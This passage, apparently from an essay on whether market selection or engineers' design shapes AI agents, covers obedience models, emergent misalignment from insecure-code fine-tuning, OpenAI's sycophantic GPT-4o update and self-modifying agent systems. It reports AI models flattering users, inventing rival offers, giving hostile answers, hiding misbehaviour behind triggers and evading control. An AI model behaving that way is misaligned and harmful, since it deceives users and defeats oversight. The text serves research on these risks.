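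Suppose agents score from 0 to 100 for obedience and every engineer wants 100. Building on popular agents adds 2 points to the shortfall each generation, and the engineers then remove a fixed fraction of the total shortfall before release. The shortfall at release settles at 2 points if they remove half each time, and at 18 if they remove a tenth. The engineers have the same aim in both cases, but the size of the shortfall depends on how strongly they correct it, which depends on how much time and money they have and how much disobedience their tests reveal.

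### Who decides that an agent survives

A developer has the most control before release. Suppose a company finds in internal tests that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and shelves it. This is methodical selection, and the company gives up a product by doing it. A company nearly out of money might release the model anyway. Shelving a model doesn't necessarily end its line, since the developer can train a successor from the same weights.

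In the article that Boudry was answering, Müller and his co-authors argue that selection acts at several stages, so after release, platforms that want engagement or adversaries who want offensive capability may bring back traits that developers had removed. In the safety test example, suppose a developer starts with 80 docile agents and 20 disobedient ones, tests them once and publishes the weights of those that pass, including two disobedient ones. If the disobedient agents keep spreading one and a half times as fast as the docile ones and nobody tests again, they make up 59% of the population after ten generations.

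A developer's need to stay solvent can also override its engineers' aims, because a company that can't cover its costs has to close, find new money or change what it sells.

### Docile engineers' agents and impatient buyers

Suppose every engineer wants a docile agent, which stops and asks when it reaches the limit of its instructions, but buyers get more work out of a pushy one, which continues without asking. Each year, buyers spend £120 million on agents, and each developer has costs of £20 million. For every two buyers who choose a given docile agent, three choose a given pushy one. The table gives the annual profit, in millions of pounds, of a developer that keeps its agent docile.

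| Rivals selling pushy agents | Four developers | Five developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| One | 6.7 | 1.8 | −1.5 |
| Two | 4.0 | 0 | −2.9 |
| All | 1.8 | −2.9 | −5.9 |

With four developers, a company can keep its agent docile even if every rival makes its own pushy, but with six, a single rival with a pushy agent makes all the others lose money. Their engineers still want docile agents, but the companies can't keep selling them without outside money. Blume and Easley's work on investors showed that outside money can keep a less profitable firm going for a long time, so investors who share the engineers' aim can delay the point at which docile agents are withdrawn.

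Slack profits allow a developer to keep its agent docile, but don't give it a reason to. In the market with four developers, the first to switch away from a docile agent doubles its profit from £10 million to £20 million. If all four switch, each earns £10 million again, and they are left with agents that no engineer wanted. This can happen even when owners foresee it, as it did when they hired aggressive managers.

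Having few developers also means that fewer have to resist the temptation. If each independently has a 95% chance of holding out, the chance that all of them do is 81% with four developers and 36% with twenty. However, profits of £10 million attract new developers, and the slack is gone once there are six. The engineers' aim is therefore safer if entry is expensive. Published weights make entry cheaper, because a newcomer can modify an existing model instead of training its own.

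A common standard can protect the aim even with six developers. If no one may sell a pushy agent, docile agents lose no customers to them. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies that competing companies developed. Airlines compete hard on fares, but none can legally undercut the others by skipping engine maintenance. The standard has to be enforceable, however. With four developers, if inspectors catch one pushy agent in four, the fine must exceed £40 million to outweigh the £10 million gain. A developer close to bankruptcy may take the risk anyway, because it could not pay the fine.

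All of this assumes that buyers prefer the pushy agent. Boudry thinks that consumers, companies and regulators mostly reward obedience, and he cites the writer Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed AI companies toward better alignment. Where that is true, the market and the engineers favour the same trait, so the engineers' aim doesn't need protecting from buyers. This may hold for a visible trait, such as politeness to customers, but not for one that harms people other than the buyer.

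### Selection and rule-following

Brennan and colleagues study an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. They use the same kind of model that Lo and Zhao used to study the speed of adaptation, but this choice replaces the one between umbrellas and sun hats.

As with the shops, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run varies its behaviour in proportion to what the environment rewards. If the environment rewards pursuing the task in 80% of generations and observing the rule in the other 20%, then 80% of the copies in that lineage pursue the task and 20% observe the rule. Each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, although it would succeed 80% of the time if it always pursued the task. So if buyers reward observing the rule one time in five, selection favours agents that observe it one time in five, even if the engineers think they should always observe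 it.

The model compares three ways of making the choice. An agent that always pursues the task does very well in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, but its lineage dies out soon after it meets people who care about conduct. Giving the agent fixed weights for both objectives avoids this but creates a different problem. Suppose its chance of breaking the rule is

1/(1 + e^(*r* − *t*)),

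where *r* is the weighted value of observing the rule and *t* that of completing the task. If *r* is 5 and *t* is 2, it breaks the rule about 5% of the time. If the task becomes more valuable and *t* rises to 10, it does so 99% of the time, even if people never reward it for breaking the rule.

The third agent learns from experience by counting how often its environment has rewarded each objective in each situation. With enough experience, it converges on the environment's frequencies. When people supply the rewards, Brennan and colleagues call this socialization. Later training can undo it. If we set aside the agent's starting assumptions and suppose that people rewarded conduct 90 times and the task 10 times, the agent breaks the rule 10% of the time. After 20 rounds in a sandbox that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule 25% of the time, and after 80, half the time. With ten times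 as much experience of people, it would take 800 rounds to reach half. But if it counted only the last 100 rewards, about 45 rounds would be enough, however long its earlier training had lasted.

A built-in prohibition avoids this erosion, because no later experience can change it. Brennan and colleagues find it useful where one violation could end an agent's deployment, but a mistaken prohibition is harmful because experience can't correct it. In their experiments with small neural networks, the training target and the retention of experience affected socialization. They don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

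The dispute about breeding depends mainly on an assumption about who supplies the rewards. Engineers may teach an agent to follow a rule, but if they keep training it on what customers reward, and customers reward only finished work, the market has the same effect as the sandbox.

### Selection and benefit to humans

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection favours AI that helps people even though helping reduces its own reproduction. General benefits to humanity aren't enough for selection to favour such AI. If helpful AIs make people richer and people then buy more computers for every AI, the unhelpful ones gain as much without giving up any reproduction of their own.

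Helpfulness can spread among AI agents if people support the ones that helped. Copies of one AI model share weights and infrastructure, so one failure may disable them all. People may then restore the helpful copies first, in which case helping works like insurance against such failures. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that in nine generations out of ten, a selfish copy leaves two successors and a helpful copy leaves one and a half. In the tenth, a common failure disables every copy, and people restore all the helpful ones and none of the selfish ones. The lineage grows fastest if 40% of its copies are helpful.

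If 10% of the selfish copies also recover, because people misjudge them or because they can repair themselves, the best share falls to 30%. If more than about 31% recover, the best share is zero. Lo and Zhao likewise find that selection favours no helpfulness when people's accuracy in choosing which copies to restore falls below a minimum, or when the copies' ability to recover alone exceeds a maximum.

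Both conditions can weaken over time. AI lineages may invest in repairing themselves, or become so numerous that each gets too little human help. People may also stop checking which AIs are helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if selection favours some helpfulness, it may be too little to prevent human decline. But Lo and Zhao find that AIs' dependence on humans gives humans some protection. If AIs can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population leaves them more vulnerable to failures, and under the model's assumptions the AIs can't drive humans to extinction.

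People can also act much like breeders by restricting AIs they judge to be selfish. When their judgement is imperfect, weak restrictions leave selfishness advantageous, while very strong ones can favor appearing helpful or evading control over being helpful. If the restrictions end and people don't reward helpfulness in other ways, it gradually declines.

The model describes behaviour that spreads because some lineages reproduce more than others. Engineers can also retrain a selfish lineage directly, without waiting for a helpful one to replace it, as long as they can predict what the retraining will do.

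## What engineers foresee when they fine-tune an agent

Engineers can retrain an agent whose behaviour they dislike, but this gives them control only if they know what the retraining will do. The objection from design assumes that they do. If engineers predict the effects accurately, their aims are a good guide to the agents they release. Otherwise, even a deliberately trained agent can have dispositions that nobody chose.

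### Fine-tuning step by step

Suppose a company wants its negotiating agent to get lower prices. An engineer first chooses what to train it on, either examples of good negotiations for the model to imitate or a reward, such as the money saved on each purchase. Her foresight matters most here. If she knows the trade, her examples will be far better than a random sample of all possible conversations. But they will also have features she didn't choose them for. If some of the negotiators got low prices by inventing rival offers, the model will learn to do that too.

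A procedure called gradient descent then changes the weights. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score on the current batch of examples. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score and repeats this with the next batch. Because the procedure calculates which way to change each weight instead of trying changes and discarding the failures, this is a strong form of directed variation, but it is directed only towards the score.

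Let *s* be the score, *u* a measure of some other behaviour, such as honesty, and *η* the size of the step. For a small step, the two change by approximately

Δ*s* = *η* |∇*s*|² and Δ*u* = *η* ∇*u* · ∇*s*,

where ∇*s* lists how strongly each weight affects the score and ∇*u* lists how strongly each affects honesty. The score can't fall, because a square is never negative, but honesty can move either way. Suppose there are only two weights. Raising one of them by a unit adds 3 to the score and takes 2 off honesty, while raising the other adds 1 to both. A step of size 0.01 then raises the score by 0.10 and lowers honesty by 0.05.

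An engineer who has a good way to measure an agent's honesty can estimate this effect before she takes the step. If she has never thought to measure honesty, she has no *u* to put into the formula.

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, then test them and keep one. They select as a breeder does, and this favours whatever the tests measure. If two checkpoints get equally low prices but one lies more, engineers who test only prices have no reason to prefer the one that lies less.

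The same change can therefore be directed with respect to price but blind with respect to honesty, or even misdirected if its side effects on honesty are mostly bad.

### Tame foxes with floppy ears

Selecting for one trait can change others, a problem breeders had long before engineers began fine-tuning agents. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. Within about ten generations, some of the foxes also had floppy ears and white patches in their coats.

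Geneticists can describe such side effects with a formula that Russell Lande published in 1979. If breeders select only for tameness, another trait changes by *Gβ*, where *β* is the strength of selection for tameness and *G* is the genetic covariance of the two traits. This covariance measures how much the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. In fine-tuning, ∇*u* · ∇*s* corresponds to *G*.

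The fox experiment is weaker evidence than people often assume. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the founding foxes came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected for behaviour and coat, so some of the changes may be older than the experiment. The parallel with fine-tuning also has limits. Breeders wait for each generation and can see a side effect such as a floppy ear. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights in hours, and a new disposition may appear only in situations that nobody has tested.

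### Insecure code and hostile answers

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to answer programming requests with code that had security flaws. They reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that, as a side effect, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

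*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So an engineer who looked only at the code and ignored its framing would have expected insecure code to produce similar models with or without the educational framing, when in fact the models were very different.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen beforehand.

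Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 models whose weights are public. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The models completed 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions, the speaker ended the friendship if the model had trained on secure code, and threatened the other person with a gun if it had trained on insecure code.

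GPT-4o became worse on all six tests. The 12 public models were each trained twice, with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance details of training). Two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly worse in both runs, three in only one run, and seven in neither. For the three with mixed results, even an engineer who knew the exact data and model could not have been sure of the result. However, some of the disagreement between runs may be statistical noise, since an effect just short of significance counts as no effect.

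In most of the affected runs, the models learned to write insecure code before they became hostile. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant sign of broader misbehaviour. Five of the seven affected runs had a checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill and no broader misbehaviour. In the other two, the best checkpoints without misbehaviour had 75% and 87% of the skill. GPT-4o's checkpoints were unavailable, but training it with much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour and kept 98% of the skill.

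Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that engineers can avoid emergent misalignment with good training practice. Their results show that testing works but are not evidence of foresight. To find the safe checkpoints, they had to test for hostility and train a second version of each model for comparison. A company that tested only coding skill would have had no reason to stop training at step 8, because the skill was still improving.

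### Attempts to predict and prevent the side effect

Since 2025, researchers have produced emergent misalignment with many other kinds of training data, including bad advice and unusual aesthetic preferences. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight public models on 13 such datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they displayed. So an engineer might know that a dataset would be harmful without knowing which kinds of misbehaviour to expect.

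Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" already in the model, others that the model picks up the intentions implied by the examples, and others that the training process explains it. The persona theory most resembles the case of the foxes, since a single internal feature would affect many behaviours at once.

Attempts to prevent misalignment before fine-tuning have had little success so far. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested changes to the text that models learn from at that stage. Some changes made models better behaved at first, but all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Domingues and colleagues report that other measures reduce the problem without removing it. Some only hide it, so models pass the standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

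Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured foresight almost directly. They gave AI forecasters a description of a model, a sample of its training data and a definition of a failing, such as deception or flattery, and asked them to estimate the chance that fine-tuning would make the failing significantly more common. Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failing increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect foresight 1.

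The leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they simply read the material and answered. Models forecasting the effects of their own training scored 0.45. A more elaborate system scored 0.80. Its first step uses an AI model to read the dataset and rate how strongly and broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the misbehaviour increased in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it.

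The failing increased in about 22% of the test cases. On a set balanced between cases where it increased and cases where it did not, the system was right about 70% of the time, which is much better than guessing but still leaves many errors. If it is equally accurate for both kinds of case, then in 100 ordinary cases it would flag about 15 of the 22 where the failing increased, along with 23 false alarms.

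Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary training data. This usually helped on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit was unclear when they audited a model's behaviour in longer conversations. They trained models only on examples, 1,000 per dataset, so the results may not carry over to training with rewards. The forecasters were AI models, and human engineers might do better or worse.

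Engineers may well get better at predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. The side effects therefore seem to have regular causes that engineers could learn to recognise. But Chen and colleagues asked their forecasters about 16 failings that had already been named, and left the harder problem of forecasting unnamed failings to future work.

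### OpenAI's flattering update

The insecure-code experiments used data that no company would choose for a product. But in April 2025, OpenAI released an ordinary update meant to improve GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

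Engineers could miss this by testing changes separately. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If the main signal has a weight of 0.80 and users' ratings 0.20, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. The flattering answer wins only when the main signal's weight falls below 0.60. If three changes each lower that weight by 0.07, the frank answer still wins when each is tested alone, but together they lower the weight to 0.59 and the flattering answer wins.

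OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The automated tests generally looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

If users liked the new version partly because it flattered them, the A/B test selected for flattery as well as failing to detect it. In that case, the update was directed towards what users reward in the short run rather than what OpenAI wanted, much like an agent whose evaluator has the wrong target.

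Even so, the case supports part of the comparison with breeding. Although users seemed to like the version, OpenAI withdrew it because it conflicted with the company's guidelines, and added tests for flattery to its release process. Engineers removed the disposition once they saw it, although they had not foreseen it. They could do so quickly because flattery, unlike a rare failure, shows up in ordinary conversations.

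### Systems in which an AI model proposes the changes

In some newer systems, people choose the score and an AI model proposes the changes. Researchers can remove parts of such a system to see how much of its success comes from good proposals and how much from selection.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from Google DeepMind. A user supplies a working program and a second program that scores solutions. Language models suggest changes to the code, and the system scores each new version and stores good ones in a database that the models draw on for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

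AlphaEvolve's proposals are far from blind. FunSearch, an earlier Google system that used smaller language models and little background information, generated millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with only a small language model, with no background information in the prompts, or with the same starting program every time instead of earlier successes. Each restriction made the results significantly worse.

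*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared an algorithm-discovery system with and without a step in which the model looks up outside research. On a circle-packing problem, the score rose from 0.389 to 2.981 with research and to 2.735 without it, so the system achieved about 90% of the gain without research. On a problem about predicting the properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.815 with research and to 0.797 without it, so the system achieved only a quarter of the gain without research.

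The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, gives clearer evidence about selection. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started the system with one programming agent. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score and few descendants. That agent examined its failures, proposed an improvement and wrote it into its code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code. The underlying language model's weights never changed.

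The table shows the percentage of tasks that the best agents solved on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Uses the starting agent to make every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

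The system in the bottom row comes closest to design without selection. Every change was a deliberate response to observed failures, but the system kept building on the latest agent whether or not its score had improved. It gained three points on one set of problems and nothing on the other. Even in the full system, only 51% of the new agents could still edit code. These agents evidently predicted poorly which changes would work.

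The full system also did better than the version that always built on the best agent. Two ancestors of its final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so the search had to go downhill before it could go higher, which Alchian's grasshopper could not do. Better proposers also helped, since only 32.5% of the new agents could edit code when the starting agent made every modification, compared with 51% when improved agents made them. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system. They also used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models might need less selection.

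Later studies suggest that elaborate evolution is often unnecessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared several purpose-built systems with two simple methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best, and the other bases each new batch on some of the programs that worked. With equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent samples can often match evolutionary search while generating far less text.

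In mathematics, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that taking one program from the middle of a run and tuning its numerical settings by ordinary methods often did as well as the rest of the run. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), an open version of AlphaEvolve scored 0.850 on a prediction task after ten trials and peaked at 0.862 after about a thousand. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), by contrast, a plain evolutionary search needed more than twice as many trials as the full system to reach the same result on one packing problem.

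These findings weaken the case for long chains of inherited improvements more than the case for selection, since even the simplest method keeps the best of many programs. If each proposal has a 5% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent proposals will almost certainly include a solution. If the chance is one in 10,000, they will include one only about 1% of the time. When each proposal is likely enough to succeed, a single round of selection is enough, but the system still has to test the proposals because the model can't identify in advance which one will work.

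People can also limit side effects by restricting what a system may change. Google's new rule for assigning jobs to computers ranks only those that the existing software has already identified as able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to an unsuitable computer. Fine-tuning rarely has such a clear boundary, because the same weights affect many behaviours.

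Newer systems leave more of the process to the agents. People wrote the procedure that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to generate improvements, but in *Hyperagents* (2026) the agents can rewrite that procedure too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of whole families of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. In such systems, people may still deliberately choose the score while knowing less about how the agents achieve it.

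### Dispositions that nobody chose

Engineers set a disposition on purpose if they train for it successfully, or if they test for it and are willing to hold back an agent that fails. For a negotiating agent, such dispositions might include getting low prices and refusing to invent rival offers. The engineers may not know how hard the agent presses a supplier close to bankruptcy, or what it does when another agent offers it a secret deal. Training still shapes these unforeseen dispositions, but whether they last depends on the people who later buy, copy or retrain the agent.

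Side effects can also provide the variation that market selection needs. Suppose ten companies fine-tune agents for the same skill and achieve it equally well. By accident, five of the agents score 40 for pushiness and five score 60. All ten start with the same number of customers, but the number using the pushier agents grows by 50% a year while the number using the others stays the same. After three years, the pushier agents have 77% of the customers, and the average pushiness, weighted by customers, has risen from 50 to about 55. A selection argument correctly predicts this change even though every company designed its agent deliberately.

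The prediction holds only if agents keep their traits from year to year. If every company fine-tunes its agent again each year, and each time the agent is equally likely to end up at 40 or 60, the average returns to about 50, as it did for the firms that tossed a coin each January. Frequent fine-tuning can therefore prevent market selection from having a lasting effect on an untested trait, even if the engineers never think about that trait.

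If all ten companies use the same data and methods, they may instead all get the same side effect. Every agent might then score 60, leaving no variation for market selection to act on. To predict that result, an observer would need to know how the shared data affects a model, which can't be inferred from the engineers' aims or the customers' preferences.
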